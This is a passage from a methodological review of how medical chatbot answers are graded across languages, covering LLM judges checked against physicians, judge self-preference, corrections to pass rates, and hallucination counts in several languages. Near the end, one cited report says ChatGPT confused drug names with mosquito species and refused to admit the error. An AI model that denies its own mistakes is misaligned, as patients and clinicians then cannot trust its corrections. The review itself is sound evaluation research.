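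Translating a rubric doesn't by itself make scores comparable across languages. A criterion that requires the Brazilian ambulance number tests useful knowledge in Brazil, but it penalises every correct answer in Japan. An adapted criterion should keep the original's purpose and weight. In this case, the purpose is that the user learns how to call an ambulance. The Japanese physicians mostly followed this principle and changed the points for only 14 criteria.

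This doesn't fully remove the drawback, because local facts may be harder for a model to get right in one country than in another. An evaluator can address this by reporting two scores. The first covers all the localised criteria and measures how well the model serves patients in that country. The second covers only the criteria that needed no change, which makes it better for comparing languages. In *JHealthBench-L*, 240 criteria kept the translated text, and 183 of those also kept their points and belong to conversations that didn't change. The second score shouldn't be reported alone, because it leaves out the local knowledge that is difficult for models.

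Comparing scores across languages also requires using the same graders. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports results on 30 HealthBench conversations in six languages, with GPT-5.5 grading the English answers and two medical experts grading the answers in each of the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.68 in Swahili. The model may have done better in Swahili, or the experts may have graded more generously than GPT-5.5. To find out which, the experts would have to grade some English answers, or GPT-5.5 would have to grade some Swahili ones.

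## Checking an automatic grader against physicians

A grader that agrees with physicians on one set of answers may disagree with them on another, because the language, the length of the answers or the answering models have changed. An evaluator therefore needs to check it on the same kind of answers that it will grade. The check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from every answering model in every language.
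2. Have at least two clinicians label each answer without seeing the model's name, the grader's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Measure how far the clinicians agree, and have another clinician settle the disputes.
4. Compare the grader with the settled labels, separately for each criterion, answering model and language.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because a grader can't do well on a criterion that clinicians interpret differently. If clinicians disagree about what counts as a complete answer, for example, the instructions need rewriting before anyone uses them to test a grader.

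The evaluator should also decide in advance which human verdict to use as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one in which a judge model's agreement was 83% when it had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority.

The sample has to be large enough to measure both sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of the answers physicians accept that the grader also accepts. *Specificity* is the share of the answers physicians reject that the grader also rejects. With 100 physician-accepted answers, a sensitivity near 50% is uncertain by about ±10 percentage points. Weak models rarely give correct answers, so physicians have to label many answers to find 100 they accept. In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians accepted only 17.8% of the answers from Gemma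 3 4B, a small Google model. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 560 labelled answers to get 100 accepted ones.

An evaluator who uses physicians' labels to improve the judge's prompt or choose a pass mark needs a separate set of labeled cases for the final test. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, used 110 English cases with physicians' ratings to calibrate a judge criterion by criterion, and kept another 190 cases for comparing models. This keeps the calibration cases out of the models' scores, but to measure the calibrated judge's accuracy, physicians must also rate cases not used for calibration.

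### Ten physicians and 3,800 German questions

Philipp and colleagues ran a large check of this kind. Their test set, MedQADE, has 3,800 German questions, each a sentence with one gap. Five models each filled every gap with a word or short term, giving 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine judge models then labelled the answers correct, incorrect or "abstain".

The physicians and the judges had the same German instructions, except for a description of the judge's role. The instructions explained how specific an answer must be. For example, if the question asks which vitamin is important for blood clotting and the reference answer is "vitamin K", "phylloquinone" is correct because it is a chemical name for the same vitamin. "Fat-soluble vitamins" is incorrect because it is too general.

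All ten physicians rated the answers to a core of 200 questions. Two physicians rated those to each of the other 3,600, and a third rating settled most disputes. The core shows how far physicians agree, and the rest supplies many more labels at lower cost. No majority verdict was reached on 374 answers (2.0%). The team left these out of the comparisons that needed one, which makes the judges' task slightly easier because such answers are probably the most debatable.

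The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612 on the core questions. Percentage agreement alone would be misleading for comparing agreement across models, because most of Gemma 3 4B's answers were wrong, which raised chance agreement. Physicians gave the same verdict on 89.1% of its answers and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.618 against 0.656).

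The choice of questions also affects the results. The team started with 26,598 flashcards and sorted them by whether at least one of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word (a lexical match). It then chose 760 questions with a lexical match and 3,040 without. Grading an exact copy of the reference hardly takes a physician, so the physicians spent most of their time on answers that a program can't grade by comparing strings.

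As a result, the scores don't measure how well the models would do on all the flashcards. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 92.5% of the questions with a match and 59.2% of those without. The team chose to include matches for a fifth of the questions, which gave the model an overall accuracy of 66.0%. With matches for half, its accuracy would have been about 76%. The judges' agreement with physicians would probably change too, because exact copies are easy to grade.

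### Comparing a judge with a held-out physician

For each of the ten physicians, Philipp and colleagues calculated the kappa between that physician's verdicts and the majority verdicts of the other nine. They did this because a majority verdict is easier to agree with than a single colleague's.

The average was 0.709, well above the 0.612 for pairs of physicians. GPT-5.4 Mini had a kappa of 0.616 with the physicians' majority verdict, which is clearly short of 0.709, though it would seem to match a physician if the standard were 0.612.

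| Grader | Kappa with the majority | Agreement | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out physician | 0.709 | 88.3% | 2.7% to 13.7%, by difficulty |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% | 0.51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% | 0.11% |
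| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 4.23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 6.41% |

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to the physicians. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.619 to 0.754, and the physicians' is 0.668 to 0.746. The intervals overlap, but with 200 questions, the judge could still be noticeably worse than a typical physician, or slightly better.

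These judges were mostly small or older models, and the team turned their reasoning off or kept it low. Today's strongest models would probably do better. But the task is easier than most medical grading, because each answer is a word or short term. In the French study, where most answers ran to several paragraphs, the best judge had a kappa of only 0.45 with a single physician. MedQADE also uses one label for every kind of fault, so it can't show whether a judge that detects a wrong term would detect a missing warning.

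Combining judges hardly helped. The team tried majority votes among three, five or seven of the better judges. The best combination had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that gain may be overstated, because the team chose the combination and measured its kappa on the same 200 questions.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Five of the nine judges had also written answers. For each of them, Philipp and colleagues calculated how often the judge accepted its own answers and how often judges from other model families accepted the same ones. Four of the five accepted their own answers more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers less often, by 4 points.

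Judges also tended to favour answers from other models in their family, by 4 to 12 points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was 6 points lower than the outside judges' rate.

A judge's general leniency could explain these differences, but the quality of the answers can't, since all the judges graded the same ones. Phi-3.5-mini, which accepted 82% of all answers in the French study, would seem by this measure to favour almost any model. An evaluator can separate self-preference from leniency by calculating the same difference for answers from unrelated models and subtracting it. If a judge's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points higher than other judges' for its own answers and 9 points higher for answers from unrelated models, only 3 points are self-preference.

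Any true self-preference here probably comes from shared mistakes rather than style, because an answer of one or two words gives little clue to which model wrote it. A model that gives a wrong term as its answer may well mark the same term correct when it grades. Li and colleagues describe the same risk for models from one family, which may share gaps in medical knowledge. Hiding the author's name from the judge would not prevent this.

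Differences of this size could change a ranking. Physicians accepted 66.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 56.6% of GPT-5 Nano's, a gap of 9.4 points. A judge that added 10 points to GPT-5 Nano's score alone would put it first. The safest choice is a judge from a model family that produced none of the answers. If that isn't possible, physicians should label enough answers from the judge's own family to measure the bias.

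### Judges that never abstain

Physicians used the "abstain" label, meant for answers beyond their expertise, more often on harder questions. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers in the easiest group and 13.7% in the hardest, where a quarter of physicians abstained on at least 41% of answers.

Part of this pattern may be circular. The team sorted questions by the physicians' own ratings of difficulty, and a physician who doesn't know the answer is likely to rate the question as hard. The physicians also had low agreement on difficulty (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208).

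The two best judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. The two weakest abstained most, but at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. GPT-5 Nano was the only judge that abstained more often on harder questions, and its rate still reached only 1.38%, up from 0.08%.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on 12% of the core answers, and its abstentions did not help identify which ones. An evaluator who wants to send doubtful cases to a physician therefore needs another signal, such as the judge's confidence score or disagreement between judges from different model families.

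Any such signal also needs testing on labelled answers. If the judge is wrong on 12% of all answers and also on 12% of those it marks as doubtful, the marking is useless. A useful signal would leave far fewer errors among the unmarked answers, without marking most answers for review. Physicians should still read a random sample of the unmarked answers, because judges can share a mistake. In the Polish study, seven judges all accepted answers that contained false extra statements.

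### Three languages, three levels of agreement

In *HealMed*, experts and a judge model scored answers in Thai, Chinese and Japanese from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including agreement with the reference. The overall score is the average across the five criteria. Three models each answered 15 questions, giving 45 answers per language.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
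|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

In Japanese, nearly two-thirds of the judge's scores were within one point of the experts', but the concordance coefficient was close to zero. This can happen because the experts gave almost every Japanese answer a high score. A program that gave every answer a 4 would be within one point of any expert score from 3 to 5, but its concordance would be 0 because its scores would not vary with the quality of the answers.

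The usual formula for concordance shows how this happens:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of the experts' scores + variance of the judge's scores + (difference in averages)²)

The covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't be large if one set hardly varies. As an invented example, suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the judge's have one of 0.6, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09. Using the actual difference of about 0.76 points between the average scores in Japanese, concordance is 0.18 / (0.09 + 0.36 + 0.58), or about 0.17. If the differences followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the pairs of scores would still be within one point of each other.

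An evaluator could remove the difference in averages by adding 0.76 points to every score from the judge, but in this example that would raise concordance only to 0.40. It would still be low because either the judge and the experts rank the answers differently, or the answers vary too little in quality for anyone to rank them reliably. To find out which, the evaluator would need a second Japanese expert to score the same answers. If the two experts also had low concordance with each other, the sample would need more bad answers before it could test a judge.

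The gap between the judge's scores and the experts' also differs by criterion. In Chinese, the judge's average was 0.29 points lower for agreement with clinical consensus and 0.49 points lower for safety. Applying a single correction to all criteria would therefore leave errors in most of them.

All these figures are rough because each language had only 15 questions. But the gap between Thai and Japanese is large enough to show that a judge that does well in one language may not do well in another. The team compared the judge with experts only in these three languages, so its scores in Swahili and Zulu haven't been checked this way.

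### What a ranking test can't show

Some evaluators check only whether a judge ranks the answering models in the same order as people do. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* used this approach for its 940 open-ended questions in Arabic. The researchers took 18 models' answers to 100 of the questions, 1,800 answers in all. The 54 answers that exactly matched the reference automatically counted as correct. Two final-year medical students independently labelled the rest without seeing the judge's verdicts.

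To pass the test, an automatic grader's ranking of the models needed a correlation of at least 0.8 with the students' ranking. The judge, GPT-5.2, passed with 0.98, while BERTScore failed with 0.72.

A ranking correlation of 0.98 is a good sign if the aim is to separate strong models from weak ones, but the pass rates behind it are far apart:

| Answering model | Judge accepted | Students accepted |
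|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 84% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 26% | 50% |
| Jais-2-8B | 23% | 45.5% |
| SILMA-9B | 22% | 32% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 18% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 6.5% |

A hospital that read only the judge's results would think GPT-5.2 got more than a third of the questions wrong, when the students rejected 16% of its answers. A ranking test can't detect this gap, because subtracting 20 points from every model's score, or halving every score, doesn't change the order.

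The test is also easy to pass when the models differ as much as these do, with acceptance rates from 6.5% to 87.5%. A judge can rank the best models above the worst and still get close comparisons wrong. The judge put SILMA 4 points above Aya, while the students put Aya 7 points ahead. The high overall correlation would not help someone choose between those two models.

A judge can rank models correctly and still be wrong about particular answers, since wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Before using the judge to find dangerous answers, an evaluator has to compare its verdicts with the human labels answer by answer.

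Wrong reference answers may account for some of the gap in pass rates. Both students thought about 6% of the questions had a wrong reference answer. The judge would tend to reject correct answers to those questions, while the students might have accepted them. But those questions can explain at most 6 points of a gap that exceeds 20 for the best models, so the judge must also have been stricter than the students about other answers. An evaluator who finds wrong reference answers should correct them or drop the questions, and then grade all the models again.

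The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.2 favoured its own answers, and found that the judge and the students ranked it similarly. The pass rates are stronger evidence that it showed little or no favouritism. The judge's pass rate for GPT-5.2 was 22 points below the students', compared with 24 points for Gemini and 23.5 for Claude, so any advantage was very small. This differs from the German results, although the German study used smaller judges and compared them with other judges instead of with people.

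After this test, the team used the same kind of judge for conversations between doctors and patients without comparing it with human labels again. This is risky because the task had changed from recognising a short medical term to deciding whether a reply of several sentences reached the right clinical conclusion.

### From English to Kinyarwanda

There is little evidence on how well judge models work in lower-resource languages. Li and colleagues warn that they perform worse and cost more in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English. They cite *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2025), a study of questions that Rwandan community health workers asked when they needed help with clinical decisions. Six clinicians and five judge models used 11 criteria to score answers written by people and by AI.

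The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria. Combining several judges added only one more, which fits with the German result. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, so the choice of judge could change a model's score considerably. The judges' performance and value for money both fell substantially when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

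This is direct evidence about medical grading in a lower-resource language, because the judges were compared against clinicians' own scores. But it covers only one such language, and the judges date from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the drop may now be smaller. An evaluator working in Swahili or Zulu can't tell from this result whether the same drop will occur there, and needs clinicians who speak the language to label a sample.

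Unlike an average over all 11 criteria, results for each criterion show which ones are safe to automate. If a judge matches clinicians on four criteria, an evaluator can automate those four and leave the other seven to people.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

Once physicians have measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can correct the pass rate it reports. The grader accepts some of the right answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones:

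reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the French study, GPT-5.1 had a sensitivity of 0.32 and a specificity of 0.957, and it accepted 12.6% of the answers. The corrected acceptance rate is (0.126 + 0.957 − 1) / (0.32 + 0.957 − 1) = 0.083 / 0.277, or 0.30. This necessarily matches the physician's acceptance rate of 30%, because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same 500 answers. The formula is useful when the same judge grades new answers that no physician has read.

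The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because dividing by 0.277 multiplies any error in the reported rate by 3.6. If the judge accepts 12.6% of 500 new answers, chance variation alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about ±10 percentage points. The sensitivity is also uncertain, since it is estimated from 150 correct answers. If it were 0.25, the corrected rate would be 40%, and if it were 0.40, the corrected rate would be 23%. With a judge that has higher sensitivity and specificity, the correction is smaller and the result is more precise.

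A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same error rates for every answering model. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly, but the judge recognises one model's correct answers more easily, perhaps because they are longer:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.957 | 0.957 |
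| Reported rate | 18% | 32% |
| Corrected with a sensitivity of 0.32 | 50% | 101% |

The correction gives the right result for the first model but an impossible one for the second. It also widens the gap between two equally good models from 14 points to 51. An evaluator can tell from an impossible result that something is wrong, but if the second model had a true rate of 30%, the corrected figure would be about 60%, which looks plausible.

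Such differences occur in practice. In the French study, the physician accepted 22% of the answers from the two terse models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 9%. Correcting the 9% with Gemini's overall error rates gives an estimate of −3%.

The judge's sensitivity also differed between models in the Arabic results. If the judge never accepted a wrong answer, it recognised 62 of every 84 correct answers from GPT-5.2 (74%), but only 26 of every 50 from Mistral-Small (52%). Wrong acceptances would lower both figures but couldn't make them equal, because even if the judge had accepted every wrong answer from GPT-5.2, its sensitivity for that model would still be 55%, above the 52% maximum for Mistral-Small. An evaluator who applied the 74% to Mistral-Small would correct its pass rate from 26% to 35%, far below the students' 50%.

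One solution is to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each answering model. If clinicians have labelled a random sample of each model's answers, there is also a simpler method that doesn't need either figure:

estimated true rate = grader's rate on all answers + (clinicians' rate − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

On all 940 Arabic questions, the judge accepted 30.1% of Mistral-Small's answers. On the 100 labelled questions, the students accepted 24 points more than the judge did, so the estimate for the full set is 54%. For GPT-5.2, the correction raises the judge's 62.6% to about 85%. Each model gets its own correction, which accounts for the judge being stricter with one than with the other. With 100 labelled answers per model, each estimate is uncertain by roughly ±9 points, so comparing two models of similar quality would take several hundred labels for each.

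## What has been measured about invented and missing content outside English

Few studies outside English have counted invented or missing medical statements, and they count different things. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, covers 21 sources, only five of them empirical. The reviewers did not pool the results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

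In some studies, clinicians count false or missing statements. Other studies report wrong answer choices, wrong diagnoses or low scores from a judge model. Only a count of false or unsupported statements measures hallucination. A model may choose the wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, and a judge model may give a low score because an answer is incomplete, badly worded or in the wrong language.

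*Better to Ask in English* (2023) describes XLingEval, an early benchmark that compared models' answers with expert reference answers. It recorded separately whether an answer contradicted the reference and whether it covered the expected points. An automatic grader did most of the grading, and people checked it. According to Schlicht and colleagues, the benchmark showed substantial differences between languages in accuracy, consistency and verifiability. The models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

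### What clinicians have counted

The most recent count is for Chinese. Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, asked six models 36 questions in English and Chinese about a disease in which bone in the hip joint dies. Two orthopaedic specialists graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They recorded a hallucination when an answer made a factual statement that the clinical guidelines contradicted or didn't support. They also checked for unsafe advice and found only minor omissions that were unlikely to delay care.

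| Model (36 answers per language) | Hallucination, English | Hallucination, Chinese | Minor omission, English | Minor omission, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All six (216 answers) | 4 (1.9%) | 4 (1.9%) | 8 (3.7%) | 16 (7.4%) |

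Hallucinations were equally rare in both languages. With only 216 answers per language, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so a moderate difference between the languages could have gone unnoticed. Models with a web search function could use it, which may have kept the rate low.

Omissions were twice as common in Chinese (16 versus 8). The whole increase came from ChatGPT and Claude, since the other four models together had six omissions in each language. The difference could still be due to chance. The specialists counted only omissions that affected safety, so the figures don't show how much other useful content was missing.

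The closest measure in Arabic is a count of harmful or contradictory advice. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in March 2026. They wrote 23 questions about how people with diabetes should adjust their drugs while fasting, and asked each one twice in each language, two weeks apart. They compared the answers with an international guideline.

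| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent with the guideline | 106 (76.8%) | 107 (77.5%) |
| Partly consistent | 21 (15.2%) | 12 (8.7%) |
| Harmful or contradicts the guideline | 11 (8.0%) | 19 (13.8%) |

The chatbots gave fully correct answers about equally often in English and Arabic, but their imperfect answers were more often harmful in Arabic. The number of harmful answers rose from 2 in English to 8 in Arabic for Gemini and from 2 to 6 for Copilot, but fell from 7 to 5 for ChatGPT. The effect of language was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated a question after two weeks, the accuracy score was the same only 67% of the time, so another round could have given a different gap. The scorers also knew which chatbot they were grading.

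This count includes false advice but doesn't separate invented statements from other departures from the guideline. Alomair and colleagues scored missing content separately, by how many recommended elements each answer covered, such as glucose monitoring and when to break the fast. The average score was 3.75 out of 4 in English and 3.66 in Arabic, and the difference was not statistically significant.

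In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026), two dentists labelled 2,700 answers in Polish and English. They agreed well on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.72) but much less on which contained a hallucination (0.39). The orthopaedic specialists agreed more about hallucinations (0.89), perhaps because they checked answers against a fixed set of guidelines, while the dentists looked for any factual error or made-up term. But the specialists found only eight hallucinations, so their kappa depends on very few cases.

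In the dentists' clearest result, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, gave harmful answers markedly more often in Polish than in English. "Harmful" included both dangerous advice and failure to refer an urgent case, so this is not a hallucination rate. The published percentages are also higher than the rate for single answers, because each model answered every question five times and a question counted as harmful if either dentist objected to any of the five answers. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, about 41% of questions would count as harmful.

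The largest measured difference in invented content comes from a different task, extracting short statements about patients from interview notes. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, 301 of the 997 statements a model extracted from Korean notes (30.2%) contained information that was not in the notes. When the model worked from English translations of the notes, the figure was 134 of 1,003 (13.4%). For example, the model mentioned disturbed sleep in a patient with depression when the note contained nothing about sleep. Some errors were mistranslations, such as "grandmother" for "mother".

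These figures measure hallucination, because anyone can check the statements against the notes. But they don't show how often a model invents facts when it answers a medical question in Korean, since extracting information from a text and recalling medical knowledge are different tasks.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports false or fabricated content in 50 of 1,469 outputs (3.4%) from primary care in Nairobi. This count is also only indirectly relevant, because the quoted notes use English abbreviations and so it is not a rate for Swahili. Some of the errors came from unfamiliar local context. The system read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although oxygen levels are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

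Other reports give examples of errors without measuring how often they occur. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which tested Chinese answers about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT mistook the names of common drugs for those of mosquito species and refused to admit the error.

### Yes-or-no questions and resuscitation doses

In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models answered almost as accurately in Chinese as in English. They asked 11 models 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections, and two bilingual clinical experts graded the answers. The models were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese, a difference of 24 answers out of 1,650.

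The questions were too easy to reveal much about language, because the gap between languages can only be small when nearly every answer is right. The accuracy score also does not measure whether a correct "yes" came with an invented explanation. Some answers marked wrong contained no false statement, because the experts counted "I do not know" as incorrect. When a second prompt explicitly allowed the models to say this, accuracy fell to about 91% to 92% in both languages. Some of that drop may come from "I do not know" answers rather than false ones.

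Averages can also hide a dangerous error on a single question. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on training questions about reviving newborns in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*. One question, included in both languages, asked about the volume of the flush, the fluid given after adrenaline to wash the drug into the bloodstream. Each model answered it three times in each language.

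| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Xu and colleagues also found that the answers about adrenaline varied with the language, and they suggest that each model does better in the language that dominated its training. That is plausible, but one question is too few to establish a pattern.

ChatGPT got 90% of the 38 Chinese questions right and 95% of one set of 21 English ones, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets contained mostly different questions. The scores also don't separate false statements from omissions, because the neonatologists who graded the answers marked incomplete short answers as incorrect. The flush volume result still shows that a model can state a clinical fact correctly in one language and repeatedly get it wrong in another.

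### Polish case histories and rare diseases in ten languages

Two larger studies of diagnosis seem to contradict each other. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between English and Polish for some models. The study used 30 short case histories based on real patients, kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Six models each wrote one answer per case in each language, and two physicians graded all 360 answers.

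An answer could earn up to 24 points. The model proposed three possible diagnoses, each worth up to seven points: one for a plausible diagnosis, two for the findings that supported it, two for the findings against it and two for the tests needed to confirm it. The final diagnosis was worth two more points, and the decision whether to admit the patient was worth one.

| Model | English score minus Polish score |
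|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.97 |
| Meditron3-70B | 4.57 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 2.78 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 |

Each difference is uncertain by about two points. GPT-5 scored about 19 points in both languages. Bielik, a Polish model, also had almost no gap but scored only about 11 points in each, so a model can be equally poor in two languages.

The gaps were more evident in the proposed diagnoses, the reasoning and the choice of tests than in the final diagnosis. Incomplete tests earned one point and wrong tests none, so omissions could explain part of a low score, but the total doesn't show how much. The total also isn't a count of invented findings.

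Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, tested GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B on 4,917 published cases of genetic disease. They found similar results in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other languages. It put the correct diagnosis in its first three in 27.0% of cases in English and in 25.4% to 28.6% in the others.

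Better models can't fully explain why this study found so little difference between languages, because Meditron3-70B was tested in both studies. On the case histories, it scored 4.57 points lower in Polish than in English. On the rare diseases, it ranked the correct diagnosis in its top three in 20.9% of English cases and about 20.5% of Czech cases, and Czech is closely related to Polish.

The tasks and scoring are a more likely explanation. The Polish study gave the models connected case histories and required them to explain their reasoning in Polish. Chimirri and colleagues used a template to turn each case into a list of symptoms and signs, with medical terms that experts had already translated. The model had to reply with disease names in English, which a program matched to a medical vocabulary. A model that misses a detail in a Polish case history or can't explain itself well in Polish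 loses points when a physician grades it, but neither weakness matters much in a test that requires only a disease name.

To check whether replying in English made a difference, Chimirri and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish. They found no consistent effect on the diagnosis. They didn't score the reasoning, so the check doesn't show whether the reply language affects it. The ten languages in the study all have plenty of text online, so the results may not apply to Swahili or Zulu.

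Even in these languages, the percentages exclude cases where GPT-4o gave no usable list of diagnoses, which happened in 247 Japanese cases and one English case. Counting these as failures lowers the share of Japanese cases with a correct first diagnosis from 16.9% to 16.1%.

GPT-4o's first choice was wrong in about four out of five cases, but the task was to suggest possible diagnoses for diseases that doctors also find hard to identify. These errors are not hallucinations in the usual sense, because a wrong suggestion becomes a false statement only if the model presents it as established fact.

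### Low scores in Swahili and Zulu

*HealMed* reports the largest differences between languages in open medical answers. Ten models answered its 400 open questions in all nine languages, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table also includes accuracy on its multiple-choice and inference items, which 14 models answered and which need no judge.

| Language | Open answers scoring below 3 | Average open score compared with English | Accuracy on other items compared with English |
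|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.3% | | |
| Chinese, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | 17.4% | 0.09 to 0.27 lower | 2.1 to 6.5 points lower |
| Thai | 22.8% | 0.36 lower | 5.9 points lower |
| Swahili | 47.2% | 0.94 lower | 15.4 points lower |
| Zulu | 59.7% | 1.26 lower | 28.9 points lower |

The score combines completeness with accuracy and safety, so an answer can score below 3 for omitting essential content, containing false statements, or both. The 59.7% figure for Zulu is therefore not a hallucination rate.

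Many of the problems were with language. The judge flagged terminology problems in 50.0% of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones, major fluency problems in 39.6% and 52.7%, and wrong or mixed languages in 17.0% and 30.9%. Safety scores of 2 or lower were less common, at 16.6% and 22.5%. Language faults don't directly lower the main score, but a wrong medical term can also make an answer unclear or false.

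The results differ greatly between models. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six languages with more digital text and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both groups. The other eight models, all with downloadable weights, did worse in the second group, and Qwen2.5 72B lost 1.35 points. The high failure rates in Swahili and Zulu come from a panel of mostly open models, several from 2024, so they don't apply to someone using GPT-5.4.

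The team never compared the judge with experts in Swahili or Zulu. If the judge was as strict in those languages as in Japanese, an expert would have passed some of the answers it scored below 3. It could also have been too lenient and missed errors.

Still, the judge probably did not cause the whole drop. Accuracy also fell sharply on the multiple-choice and inference items, where the grader only compares the model's choice with the answer key. The judge also gave GPT-5.4 high scores in these languages, so it did not mark down everything. There is therefore good evidence that many open models do worse in Swahili and Zulu, but the exact failure rates are uncertain.

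Refusals also account for a small amount of missing content. GPT-4o refused none of the English questions, 1.5% of the Swahili questions and 2.0% of the Zulu questions. GPT-5.4 refused no questions in any of the three languages.

### Closeness to English Wikipedia

Schlicht and colleagues measured whether models' health answers agree more with English Wikipedia or with Wikipedia in the user's language. They took health articles in English, Turkish, German, Italian and Chinese, and used GPT-4o-mini to find facts that appeared both in English and in another language. They asked three open models questions about these facts and compared each answer with the matching passages.

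Native speakers reviewed 50 facts per language to check the matching. The table shows the F1 for this check and for random guessing, followed by how closely Llama 3.3 70B's answers agreed with each version of Wikipedia. AlignScore, an automatic metric, scores this agreement from 0 to 100.

| Language of the question | Fact matching (F1) | Random guessing (F1) | Agreement with Wikipedia in that language | Agreement with English Wikipedia |
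|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.57 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.54 | 22.4 | 28.1 |
| German | 0.68 | 0.48 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Italian | 0.64 | 0.54 | 20.2 | 23.5 |

Answers in all four languages were closer to English Wikipedia, and the same was true of the other two models. But the method may favour English. AlignScore works only on English text, so the team translated the other passages and the answers. When a question had several matching English passages, the team used only the highest score, which gave English more chances of a good match. The difference for German was only 0.5 points, so such a bias could explain all of it.

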